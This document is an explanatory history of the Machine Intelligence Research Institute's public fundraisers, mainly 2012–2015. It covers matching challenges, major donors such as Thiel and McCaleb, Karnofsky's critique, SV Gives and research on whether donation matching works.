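# MIRI's annual public fundraisers from 2013 to 2020

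## MIRI and its supporters before the summer of 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make smarter-than-human artificial intelligence safe. From the summer of 2013 until 2019, it ran a series of public fundraisers, each with a deadline, a target and an account of the research that donations would fund. It held no formal fundraiser in 2020. Nearly all the figures come from MIRI's own posts and newsletters, and many of them can't be checked independently.

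Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to its entry on the EA Forum. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that later became MIRI's main institutional funder, says that MIRI's staff spent the early years mostly explaining and publicising the problem of AI safety. They wrote for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. By mid-2013 the organisation had renamed itself MIRI, sold the conference and adopted a much narrower purpose. It now wanted to spend donors' money on Friendly AI research, its early name for technical (in practice, mathematical) work on making a superintelligent system act in line with human interests.

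### Tickets and large gifts

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, interviewed several people from the institute about its work and finances. According to Karnofsky's notes (2011), which the institute's staff corrected, it spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Salaries were modest (Yudkowsky earned $80,000). The staff told Karnofsky that they had no immediate plans for more money, although a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

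An outsider who examined the institute's tax filings up to 2009 found the same dependence in earlier years. According to *SIAI* (2011), Thiel and two other donors, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra, gave a total of $323,000 in 2007, most of that year's public support. The outsider had expected to find many small donors and admitted being wrong.

The same analysis contains an early warning about the institute's runway, the length of time it could keep operating on the money it held if no more came in. The institute had run a surplus in every year except 2008, but its assets would not have covered a year of spending at the existing rate.

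The institute also earned money from the Summit, which began in 2006 and was free until 2008, when the institute started charging for registration and accepting sponsors. By 2010 the conference was making a surplus. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, wrote that this revenue had come mainly from tickets, and that some supporters had bought tickets instead of donating, or had donated less because they had bought one. Donation figures from the Summit years therefore understate what supporters were willing to pay, and are a poor guide to how much they would give to an institute that offered only research.

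Matching challenges supplied a further part of the income. In a matching challenge one or more large donors promise to add a set sum for each dollar that others give, up to a cap. In the summer of 2011 the institute ran one with a cap of $125,000. At one dollar for each dollar, a supporter who gave $100 brought the institute $200, until the gifts of ordinary donors reached $125,000 and the backers' money ran out. (Whether such backers would have given their money anyway is a question that MIRI had to face in 2015.)

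### Where the donors came from

Donors came largely from circles that already knew the institute's arguments. The most important was LessWrong, an online forum about clear reasoning and, increasingly, AI. The institute had founded it in 2009, and in its winter appeal there, the Singularity Institute (2012) reminded readers that it maintained the site and that its salaried staff wrote much of the core content. The best-known part was the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, and many of the larger donors later told MIRI that his posts had led them to the institute. MIRI was therefore raising money from an audience that its own employees had gathered, which made the audience loyal but fairly small.

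This audience overlapped with the effective altruism movement, whose followers try to spend their money or time where it does the most good. Some favour reducing poverty, and others favour preventing catastrophes that could end humanity. In a summer 2013 newsletter, Muehlhauser (2013) reported on MIRI's appearance at the Effective Altruism Summit in Oakland, which about sixty people attended, and presented Friendly AI research as a candidate for the most efficient cause. Some effective altruists practise "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The institute encouraged something similar when its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) listed making money to fund Friendly AI research as one way readers could reduce the risk from AI.

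During 2012 the institute was building up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches techniques for better reasoning. CFAR held five workshops that year, including one for entrepreneurs and one for mathematically gifted teenagers. By 2013 it was a separate organisation with its own finances and fundraiser. Some donors who had supported the institute for its rationality work moved their gifts to CFAR, as MIRI had planned. The two organisations' accounts for 2012 are hard to separate, and Muehlhauser warned against reading too much into comparisons between 2013 and earlier years.

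### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky had been sceptical of the institute for some time. In a post for GiveWell (2010) he took the risks of AI seriously but did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors, and in the 2011 interview he asked for achievements that outsiders would find impressive. He still deferred then to people who knew more about AI than he did, but he stopped doing so in May 2012, when he posted a critique of the institute on LessWrong. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute and argued that withholding money would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving it.

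Karnofsky had three objections to the research programme. The institute wanted to work out a "Friendly" utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes that a very powerful system could pursue without harming people. Even if the institute built such a system and showed a proof of its safety to a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world, Karnofsky put the chance that switching it on would lead to catastrophe above 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them step by step, and that a single mistake in the values, the proof or the system's picture of the world would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

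Karnofsky's next objection concerned the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores many routes and shows the best one to a driver, who may ignore it. An agent would also drive the route. Karnofsky thought that a very intelligent program could work like Google Maps, since nearly all existing software does, and that such a tool might help people so much with AI safety that earlier theory would become redundant. Yudkowsky had already argued that even a system which only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague. He also addressed the argument that someone would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals, answering that a programmer reckless enough to do so would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness.

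Finally, he thought the institute's picture of the future was too specific. It depended on a sudden jump to general AI, and he saw an over 90% chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation itself probably mattered more to fundraising. He said that its staff produced few publications per person and were busy with forum posts and rationality training, although the institute's stated goal was Friendly AI. He found no clear measures by which the institute was willing to be judged. He also complained that it had never properly explained in public a 2009 theft of $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He suggested that donors who cared about the cause could put their money into a fund reserved for later grants in the same field.

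Some supporters responded that even a tiny chance of success justified a gift, because the future of humanity was at stake. Karnofsky rejected this argument, and the institute's representatives had told him in 2011 that they rejected it too. Yet Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied on it. At least one important donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, wanted more than a tiny chance of success. In a published conversation, Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011), he praised the Summit but said he would like to see more tools that made AI development safer, such as hidden tripwires that shut a system down when it misbehaves.

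### How the institute answered

Muehlhauser, who had only recently taken charge, read a draft and told Karnofsky that most of the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways that the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He marked three texts as official: his full response, Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a long comment on organisational improvements, and an essay by Yudkowsky on tool AI. On the research, the institute answered that tool AI has safety problems of its own, and that a Friendly AI team would not blindly pursue one design, because part of its job was to judge which approaches, including tools, were worth pursuing.

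In the discussion under the reply, Muehlhauser wrote that an outside accountant already prepared the institute's tax filings, and that it was now hiring a bookkeeper so that another accountant could audit its books. This also cost money, and he offered to honour any gift earmarked for the audit. He said the board had reported the theft partly because it felt it owed donors honesty, though it knew they might punish it for the disclosure. Yudkowsky wrote that people should probably fund CFAR instead if his writings had not convinced them of his mathematical promise.

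Readers were divided. One passed on a sceptic's summary of the reply, "yes we are bad but we will improve". Karnofsky thanked the institute for its thoughtful answers but did not concede the main point. He added that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team would have to be. A group with one narrow technical task could more easily show that nobody else was doing it.

### The sale of the Summit and the winter drive of 2012

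Six months later the institute narrowed its mission. Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute announced that after twelve years of movement-building it would spend a much larger share of its budget on research. There is only limited evidence that this was a response to Karnofsky. He had noted in May that the institute was already spinning off its rationality training, and Muehlhauser gave a different reason for the change, saying that the community had grown large enough to supply researchers whom the institute could hire if it had the money.

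The sale also led to the institute's new name. The institute had agreed with the buyer to avoid confusion between two organisations called "Singularity", and it announced its current name at the end of January 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Researchers had told the staff that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded partisan, so a fairly neutral name suited the new direction.

The sale of the conference helped the annual budget less than one might expect. Neither the newsletter nor the winter appeal gave a price, and MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) told donors that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, not to daily operations. MIRI had also lost the conference's revenue and still had to cover its ordinary expenses.

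The winter appeal offered to match gifts dollar for dollar up to $115,000. Eight named backers put up the matching money, including Rob Zahra, one of the three large donors of 2007, and Mihály Bárász, who had just taken part in the institute's November workshop on Friendly AI. The drive was due to close on 5 January 2013, but the institute extended it to 20 January. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reported $93,000 raised, which was $22,000 short of the goal. After 45 days, MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* announced that the drive had met its $115,000 goal and raised $230,000.

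Both figures are correct. The goal counted only what donors gave in response to the appeal, while the drive total, the sum that MIRI reports for a fundraiser, can also include matching funds and pledges. Here the $230,000 total consisted of $115,000 from donors and $115,000 from eight backers who had committed their money before the appeal opened. This matters when comparing the total with those of later drives that had no matching. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) mentions a cause of smaller discrepancies, which is that staff often correct the contribution records after publishing a figure. The result was ordinary for MIRI, a little below the $250,000 that its *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) gave as the average for its winter drives over the five years before 2015.

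The appeal had listed what the institute would do in the coming months, without giving a cost for any item. By July 2013 a donor could check most of the list against Muehlhauser's newsletter. The institute had its new name and website. It had released one of the three promised ebooks and six papers, including a survey of responses to catastrophic AI risk that the appeal had promised by title. Yudkowsky had begun to publish his series on open problems.

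In one of the papers, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a machine that must approve its successor before rewriting itself. A straightforward formal version fails because a consistent system of logic cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound, so the machine cannot approve a successor that reasons in the same way. They found ways around part of the difficulty. Another paper, which grew out of a workshop in April, used related logic to show how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each would normally do better by betraying the other.

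The institute had made the least progress on the largest item on the list, a Friendly AI team. In December it had said that it would try hard to recruit enough mathematical talent to launch one. In July Muehlhauser still listed the team under future plans, and now expected the recruiting to take several years.

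## Matching drives in 2013 and 2014

MIRI ran four matching challenges between the summer of 2013 and January 2015, and donors gave enough to secure the full match in each. The totals below include the matching money.

| Drive | Matching money | Drive total | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | $200,000 from four donors | $400,000 | "dozens" |
| Winter 2013 | $250,000 from Peter Thiel | about $333,000 to $400,000 (calculated below) | ten new large donors, others not stated |
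| Summer 2014 | $200,000 from three donors | just over $400,000 | 116 |
| Winter 2014 | $100,000 from the Thiel Foundation | $200,000 | 83 |

### Summer 2013

The first drive ran until 15 August 2013. Jaan Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev put up $200,000 to match other people's gifts dollar for dollar (MIRI, 2013). Merritt had developed x264, a software library for compressing video. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists him and Tallinn among the few donors who have given at least $500,000 over the organisation's history. MIRI did not say how the four divided the sum, but it recorded $100,000 from Tallinn for the year from March 2013, so he may have supplied as much as half.

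At 8:45 on the last evening of the drive, MIRI wrote on its Facebook page that it was $555 short of its goal, and eight minutes later a supporter named Benjamin Hoffman gave exactly that amount. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) announced a total of $400,000, the most any MIRI fundraiser had raised. Excluding the half that came from the backers, donors gave $200,000, up from $115,000 in the winter drive of 2012.

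MIRI said it would use the money to hold many more research workshops, including one in September and one in December that the mathematician John Baez would attend. Yudkowsky would continue to describe open problems in Friendly AI so that people outside MIRI could work on them. MIRI also planned more essays on strategy and two ebooks, one of them an edited version of the Sequences. Its most ambitious plan was still the Friendly AI team, for which it wanted to prepare offices and endowments. As in the previous winter, MIRI gave no cost for any of these plans, so donors could not tell which ones it would cut back if the drive fell short.

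By December MIRI had held three more workshops, including its first in Europe, and published one of the ebooks, a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might overtake people. Yudkowsky was explaining open problems in Facebook discussions for others to write up in a more conventional form. The book of the Sequences did not come out until March 2015.

The research output is harder to judge. Muehlhauser later counted ten technical papers and reports for 2013, but seven were unusually short reports that followed directly from the December workshop, so the total overstates how much finished research the money produced.

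### Thiel's three-to-one match

Peter Thiel offered up to $250,000 to supply all the matching money for the next drive, which was due to run until 15 January 2014. He would add one dollar to each dollar from most donors and three to each dollar from "new large donors", whom MIRI defined as people who gave $5,000 or more after giving less than $5,000 in total before. MIRI warned that it might never be able to repeat the offer, and said that it did not expect to use all of Thiel's money unless many people took up the offer.

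MIRI counted six months of pledged monthly payments as a single gift, so a donor could reach the $5,000 needed to qualify by pledging $834 a month. It also counted matching donations from employers. A donor whose employer matched gifts dollar for dollar could qualify by giving $2,500, or $417 a month for six months. The employer would add $2,500 and Thiel $15,000, for a total of $20,000 to MIRI. Gifts of Bitcoin and XRP, another digital currency, counted at their market value on the day of the gift. Both had recently jumped in price, so some holders could qualify with coins that had cost them much less than $5,000.

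Donors filled the winter 2013 match three weeks before the deadline. In *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!*, MIRI credited the three-to-one offer, which had attracted ten new large donors, an unusually high number. The final gift came from Patrick LaVictoire, whom MIRI hired as a researcher in March 2015. MIRI told anyone deciding between it and CFAR to give to CFAR, whose fundraiser was still open.

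MIRI did not state a drive total when it closed the appeal, but the terms of the match set limits on it. What follows is a calculation from those terms, not a figure that MIRI reported. Call the money that Thiel matched at one to one A, and the money that he matched at three to one B. Since his $250,000 ran out,

A + 3B = $250,000.

The donors themselves gave A + B. Adding Thiel's share gives a drive total of $250,000 + A + B, which is the same as $500,000 − 2B. Ten gifts of at least $5,000 put B at $50,000 or more, so the total cannot have been above $400,000. At the other extreme, A is zero and B is about $83,000, which gives a total of about $333,000. That would mean that nobody gave at the ordinary rate, which is hard to believe of an appeal to all MIRI's supporters, so the true figure was probably some way above the minimum. (The calculation assumes that all ten gifts received the full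 three-to-one match and that MIRI counted nothing given after the match was full.)

Under the special offer, each dollar from a new large donor used up three of Thiel's dollars and so lowered the largest possible total by two dollars. If ordinary donors had filled the whole match, MIRI would have received $500,000, but it did not think they would. At the upper limit, donors gave $150,000 of their own, which brought the total to $400,000 with the match. The same gifts would have produced $300,000 with one-to-one matching throughout. The offer was therefore good for MIRI if Thiel would otherwise have kept the unused money, and it also brought in ten people who might give large sums again.

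In the appeal, MIRI put hiring researchers first. It planned to look for candidates at its workshops and hire them as they became available. It also promised more workshops, more written-up open problems and a short introductory book, *Smarter Than Us*, which it published in 2014. MIRI made the hires within a few months, but with considerable help from a gift it had not planned for.

### Jed McCaleb's XRP

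In January 2014 MIRI (2014) announced that Jed McCaleb had made a large donation in XRP, the currency of the Ripple payments network. McCaleb had created Ripple and, before that, the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. The gift was worth about $525,000 at the time, making it the largest single donation MIRI had received. MIRI treated it as separate from the winter drive. Because McCaleb was a new donor, matching his gift at three to one would have used up Thiel's $250,000 several times over.

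The gift seems to have come about partly by luck. Late in 2013 Muehlhauser decided that MIRI should accept XRP as well as Bitcoin, and asked McCaleb for advice. According to CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity*, McCaleb replied that he had already been thinking of giving some to MIRI. Muehlhauser had not known that McCaleb was interested in MIRI's research. In *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*, McCaleb later explained that he had given because AI systems must reliably pursue goals in line with human values. He also became an adviser to MIRI.

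The half-million-dollar gift was in XRP, whose price was volatile. One XRP was worth about two cents when CoinDesk reported the gift, which implies a holding of roughly 25 million XRP. MIRI thought this was more than it made sense to hold. It converted some into dollars and Bitcoin, kept a large part as an investment, and offered to sell some directly to its supporters.

The sales went well at first. By 27 March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000. At the same average price, the whole gift would have brought in about $900,000, but Muehlhauser said only that MIRI might well end up with $525,000 or more.

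MIRI's tax return, as republished in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, lists "other securities" worth $512,105 at the start of 2014 and $13,996 at the end. The first figure is close to the original value of McCaleb's gift, so MIRI probably sold nearly all its XRP during the year. It also reported a loss of $129,329 on sales of securities. Some or all of that loss may have come from XRP, but MIRI did not name the currency in the return, and its sales of securities totaled $871,600. These figures are not enough to determine how much the gift finally raised.

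McCaleb gave again in 2014, this time XRP worth about $105,000, which MIRI also eventually sold. The tax return matches MIRI's own account of this donation, listing a single non-cash gift of $104,822.

The money mattered most for hiring. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's review of 2014 that McCaleb's first gift had let the research programme move ahead sooner than he had planned. MIRI began 2014 with one full-time technical researcher. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, whom it had found through its workshops, joined in April and had written or co-written four papers and reports by the summer. Soares was executive director by October 2015, when he signed the tax return. The workshops that donors had paid for in 2013 therefore led fairly directly to the team MIRI had hoped for, although the largest single contribution to its salaries came from outside the drives.

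### SV Gives

In May 2014 MIRI took part in SV Gives, a 24-hour fundraiser that the Silicon Valley Community Foundation organised for local charities. MIRI (2014) told its supporters that more than $250,000 in matching funds and prizes was available from people who would not normally give to it. The match was clearly counterfactual for MIRI, meaning that it would not have received the money if other donors had not given. The money was not extra for charity as a whole, because whatever MIRI did not win would have gone to someone else.

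Most of the effort went into winning an hourly prize of $2,000, awarded to the charity with the most individual donors in that hour. The smallest permitted gift was $10. MIRI asked its supporters to give $10 in each hour they were awake, starting with the hours between 1 and 7 a.m. in California, when other charities' donors would mostly be asleep but MIRI's supporters abroad would be awake. If forty people each gave $10 and this was enough to win the hour, MIRI received their $400 plus the $2,000 prize.

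The organisers had accidentally set up the contest so that no charity could win more than one hourly prize, which disrupted the plan during the night. They corrected this after MIRI contacted them, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Calling all MIRI supporters for unique May 6 giving*. MIRI then won every remaining hourly prize.

The ordinary matching funds were much harder to get, because all the charities drew on the same pool. At noon, $50,000 was gone in less than four seconds, and MIRI got $2,910 of it. MIRI also narrowly lost to the Sankara Eye Foundation in a contest for the most individual donors over the whole day. The prize was $250,000 worth of Microsoft hardware, software and consulting. In *MIRI donation collaboration station redux the final push*, a supporter quoted Yudkowsky as admitting that it would not really be worth that much to MIRI.

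Shortly after midnight, MIRI put the result at $110,245 in gifts and $61,330 in prizes and matching. In the review of 2014, Muehlhauser gave slightly higher figures of about $175,000 in all and about $63,000 from prizes and matching. The awards MIRI announced during the day support the later figure for prizes and matching. They were 21 hourly prizes ($42,000), $17,230 in matching and $4,100 in smaller awards, for a total of $63,330. That is $2,000 more than the midnight figure, so MIRI had probably left one hourly prize out of its running total.

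SV Gives brought a good return for the staff time involved. MIRI reported more than 70 hours of planning, and one employee, Malo Bourgon, worked for 38 hours without a break. The gain from the $110,245 in gifts is less certain, because MIRI had urged anyone planning to give at least $10 that year to do so that day, and some of them would have given later anyway. Because of the event, the number of donors in 2014 also overstates MIRI's lasting support. Muehlhauser noted that most of the year's new donors had made small gifts during SV Gives, as had many of the lapsed donors who returned. People who gave $10 to win a contest may not have been planning to support MIRI for long.

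### Summer and winter 2014

As in summer 2013, Tallinn and Schwall put up matching money for the summer 2014 drive, this time with Edwin Evans, and the cap was again $200,000. MIRI's tax return lists Evans as chairman of its board, so his support is weaker evidence than an outsider's that the charity had persuaded people. MIRI (2014) counted 116 donors on the appeal page, and MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) put the total at more than $400,000.

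That total excludes gifts of Stellar, a new digital currency that McCaleb launched during the drive. By 15 August MIRI had accepted more than 850,000 stellars from over 3,000 accounts, but the price was too unstable to treat them like dollars. Leaving them out keeps the summer total comparable with the one for 2013. It also means that the 116 donors do not include everyone who gave that summer, though the number of people behind the Stellar accounts is unknown.

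MIRI had changed what it offered to do with the money. Workshops had been at the centre of its plans in 2013, but *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) reported that newcomers found it difficult to contribute at them and first needed better teaching materials and more time with the problems. MIRI therefore planned to hold workshops mainly for people who already knew the research, to invite individual researchers for short visits, and to give its own staff more time to think. It held only one research workshop in 2014, in May, although donors had given in the winter of 2013 to fund "more workshops". MIRI set out its doubts about workshops for newcomers in June, after it had asked for money again for SV Gives but before the summer drive opened.

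MIRI promised newcomers an overview of its technical agenda that would explain which problems it wanted solved and why to work on them. By then other organisations and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had persuaded some of their colleagues that the risks deserved attention, and those colleagues had begun to ask what they and their students could do. MIRI finished the overview around the end of the year. It also published a guide to what students should read to understand each part of its research.

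MIRI was also paying for a programme called MIRIx, in which people elsewhere organised their own groups to study the problems MIRI worked on. There were 8 groups when the summer drive opened and 13 by December, and around 85 people had attended at least one session by the time of Muehlhauser's review. The purpose was largely to find people MIRI could hire in the next year or two. MIRI had also said in the appeal that it was looking into federal research grants and discussing a formal collaboration with the University of California, Berkeley, but Muehlhauser mentioned neither in his review.

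For the 2014 winter drive, MIRI explained its backer's terms more fully than before. Muehlhauser wrote in *2014 winter matching challenge* (2014) that Thiel had pledged $150,000 unconditionally and a further $100,000 only if other donors matched it. Separating the two amounts, instead of advertising a $250,000 match as in the previous winter, addressed in advance part of the criticism of matching that MIRI took up in 2015.

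The conditional $100,000 set the size of the drive. Muehlhauser gave another reason it was smaller than the last one: MIRI had done much more of its fundraising before December. The match was full by the time of his first newsletter of the new year. *January 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015) reported a total of $200,000, and the appeal page showed 83 donors.

Most of the plans in the winter appeal continued those from the summer. The main addition was an online forum for technical discussion of Friendly AI, which a few researchers were already testing. MIRI also planned to keep hosting visitors, including LaVictoire, who came for several weeks in January. He joined the staff in March, a little over a year after completing one of MIRI's fundraisers.

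Muehlhauser knew that many readers wanted to know why a gift to MIRI would do more good than a gift to another charity. He said he could not give a detailed comparison in a fundraising announcement, and offered to discuss the question with donors by phone. The offer suited donors who already knew MIRI's arguments but was little help to anyone who wanted to check the reasoning in writing, as Karnofsky had in 2012.

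### The $1.7 million goal

The two drives of 2014 were part of a larger effort to raise $1.7 million between March 2014 and March 2015, a target Muehlhauser had announced in his review of 2013. He called it a "stretch" goal, said there was a substantial chance of missing it, and expected to spend more of his own time on fundraising.

The $1.7 million goal was 8% more than the donations MIRI listed for the previous twelve months, which add up to about $1.57 million without gifts in kind. But a third of that $1.57 million was McCaleb's XRP, which MIRI could not expect to receive every year. The other donations came to about $1.05 million, so without a similar gift, MIRI would have needed to raise over 60% more from everyone else to reach the goal.

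MIRI raised $1,237,557 in calendar 2014. This figure isn't directly comparable with the goal, because MIRI had switched its accounting to calendar years and the two periods overlap only from March to December. Still, Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI had fallen "far short", and no plausible amount from the first two months of 2015 would change that judgement.

The summer drive raised about $400,000 and the winter drive about $200,000, together just under half of the year's income. SV Gives added $175,000, Thiel's unconditional gift $150,000 and McCaleb's second gift $105,000. All other contributions came to roughly $207,000. Excluding McCaleb's gifts from both years, Muehlhauser found that donations had grown slightly since 2013.

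He explained the shortfall by saying that MIRI had decided, shortly after setting the goal, to focus on recruiting researchers instead of raising money. He still thought this was the right choice. The explanation is plausible, and the small winter drive fits it, since an organisation determined to reach $1.7 million would probably have asked for more in December. But he gave it afterwards, and the timing is not entirely clear. In June, more than two months after announcing the goal, MIRI still named heavy fundraising as one of its three main aims and was looking for a full-time director of development.

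Recruiting did not go as well as Muehlhauser had hoped either. In the same review, he wrote that the research programme had grown less in 2014 than he had planned, and he mostly blamed a lack of staff to start new recruiting efforts. More money could have paid for such staff, but MIRI was not short of it. According to the tax return, it received $1,237,556 in contributions and spent $947,787. It ended the year with about $2.3 million in cash and publicly traded investments, enough for more than two years at that rate of spending, although donors had restricted the use of some of its funds.

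## Summer 2015: matching dropped in favour of five targets

By the summer of 2015 MIRI had better prospects of raising money than ever. In January the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had brought AI researchers and safety organisations together at a conference in Puerto Rico. Soon afterwards MIRI concluded that funding for its field was about to improve and began preparing to grow. On 1 July it announced that it had won a $299,310 grant from FLI, part of the $10 million Elon Musk had given for research on keeping AI beneficial. MIRI would spend $250,000 of the grant on its own research over three years, and the rest would go to AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely effects of advanced AI.

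MIRI also announced in *Grants and fundraisers* that the summer drive would have no matching money. Donors had secured the full match in each of the previous four challenges, and MIRI still thought matching was an excellent way to get donors excited and that the deadline created a sense of urgency. But it conceded that most of its large donors were happy to give whether or not other people matched them. It also cited doubts about matching from GiveWell and from Ben Kuhn, who writes about effective altruism. MIRI's own objection was that matching drew attention to the dealings between small and large donors and away from the research their money could pay for.

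Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote on the EA Forum that the large donors who would normally have provided matching funds were giving directly to the fundraiser (Soares 2015). Peter Thiel, who had backed the previous two winter matches, cannot have been one of them, because he stopped supporting MIRI in 2015.

### When a match adds money

Suppose a backer promises m dollars for every dollar a supporter gives, and let p be the probability that the backer would have given the money anyway. On average, the supporter's dollar then raises the charity's income by

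1 + m(1 − p).

In a one-to-one match (m = 1), a supporter's dollar brings in two dollars if the backer would otherwise have kept the money (p = 0), but only one, the same as without a match, if the backer would certainly have given it anyway (p = 1). MIRI in effect conceded that p was close to 1 for most of its large donors.

The cap on a match creates another problem, even when the backer is sincere. When donors fill the match, the charity usually loses only a supporter's own gift if that supporter doesn't give, because a later donor claims the matching money instead. Benjamin Hoffman's $555 on the last evening of the summer 2013 drive may be an exception, because little time was left for anyone else to give it.

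In unusual cases, a match can cancel out the gift. The blogger jefftk, in *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, described a foundation that offered to match gifts one to one but would also make up for gifts that did not arrive. Each dollar from a supporter cost the foundation one dollar in matching and saved it two dollars in make-up payments, so the foundation gave one dollar less and the charity gained nothing.

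GiveWell had explained in December 2011 why it would not offer a match. It knew people planning six-figure gifts to its recommended charities who would almost certainly have agreed to call them matching funds, but they were going to give the money anyway. In *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving*, GiveWell called this kind of offer "illusory" and guessed that it was the most common kind. It accepted that some funders do withhold money if others don't give. A funder may agree to pay part of a project's cost only if others cover the rest, or may make a gift conditional to influence where other people give.

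GiveWell objected to using matches to influence donors, even when the match was truly conditional, because such a match can draw donors away from the charity they think best and encourages funders to turn unconditional gifts into conditional ones. Vipul Naik, a reader, replied that the funder pays for the influence, much as a supplier would by offering the charity a discount. GiveWell agreed that the extra money was real in the short run, but thought the effect on later funders might outweigh it.

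Another reader, Guy Srinivasan, had put up some of the matching money for one of the Singularity Institute's drives. He had tried to make his pledge truly conditional by saying he would spend any unmatched money on partying. GiveWell thought this sounded like extortion. It argued that if enough donors refused to respond to such threats, backers would have no reason to make them and would simply give. The exchange shows that a counterfactual match is hard to arrange with people who already support a charity, because they have to commit to spending the money on something they think is worse.

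A match makes more sense as a way to recruit new donors. In December 2013 the foundation Good Ventures offered to match up to $5 million in gifts to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. GiveWell's staff disagreed about whether this was a good use of the money, but thought it less misleading than many matches because GiveDirectly would not receive any unclaimed money. In a comment on GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities*, Carl Shulman, a researcher whose work MIRI had published, pointed out that committed donors who claimed the match would use up money intended to attract new ones. He wrote that a charity could pay for new donors more directly, and gave Thiel's three-to-one offer as an example.

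Shulman's argument is a good reason to prefer Thiel's winter 2013 offer to an ordinary match if the aim is to find new donors. He also saw that if people came to expect such offers, they might put off giving until they could afford a gift large enough to qualify. An employee of a public radio station had already told GiveWell that some listeners waited for a match before giving anything.

### What the experiments found

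Whether a match is honest is a separate question from whether it raises money. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports the largest experiment to test the usual range of match ratios. Karlan and List worked with a liberal American civil liberties nonprofit, which wrote to 50,083 previous donors in August 2005. They randomly chose 16,687 to receive an ordinary four-page appeal. The other 33,396 received the same letter with an offer to match each dollar given with one, two or three dollars. The experiment also varied the cap on the match and the example gift in the letter, but neither made a meaningful difference.

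| Offer | Share who gave | Donors' gifts per letter |
|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| 1:1 | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| 2:1 | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| 3:1 | 2.3% | $0.94 |

Across all ratios, offering a match raised the share of people who gave by 22% and the amount given by 19%, excluding the matching funds. The increase in money is the less certain result, because it was significant only at the 10% level in the simplest regression. Higher ratios had no detectable further effect. The one-to-one letters brought in $10,431 and the three-to-one letters $10,439, from almost the same number of donors.

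This result is hard to explain if donors treat a match as a discount, because getting a dollar to the charity costs half as much under a three-to-one match as under a one-to-one match. Karlan and List suggested that news of a large backer may instead reassure people about the charity or persuade them that it needs money now. MIRI's stated reason for matching, that it creates excitement and urgency, fits this result fairly well. But if donors are responding to the news of the backer, a charity might get much the same effect by announcing a large unconditional gift.

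The effect also varied by state. The match raised giving per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, but had practically no effect in states that had voted for John Kerry. Karlan and List could not explain the difference by income, education or previous giving. They thought that members of a local political minority might respond more strongly to a sign of support from someone on their side. A charity therefore can't safely assume that its own donors will respond by the average amount.

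MIRI's donors were especially unlike the people in this experiment. Karlan and List left out anyone who had previously given more than $1,000, and the remaining people's largest past gifts averaged $59. They also found that the match worked better on people who had given small amounts than on those who had given more. Everyone in the experiment was already a donor, so it did not test whether a three-to-one offer can recruit new ones, let alone persuade someone to give $5,000. The failure of three-to-one matching in this experiment is therefore only weak evidence against Thiel's offer.

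If the 19% figure applied to MIRI, its summer 2014 match would have accounted for about $32,000 of the $200,000 that donors gave in response. This is an illustration of what MIRI risked by dropping matching, not MIRI's own estimate. If the usual backers still gave, the loss would have been about 8% of the drive's $400,000 total.

Kuhn had reviewed the evidence six months before MIRI's announcement. In Kuhn (2015), in *Does donation matching work?*, he noted that people in effective altruism were offering to triple or quadruple gifts without much evidence that this helped. He found seven field experiments and had serious doubts about five of them. His best guess was that a match raises donations by about 20%, with a lot of uncertainty, while many people seemed to believe that it doubled them. (He wrote that no study had found an effect above 50% in any subgroup, which slightly understates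 the 55% that Karlan and List reported for the states that voted for Bush.)

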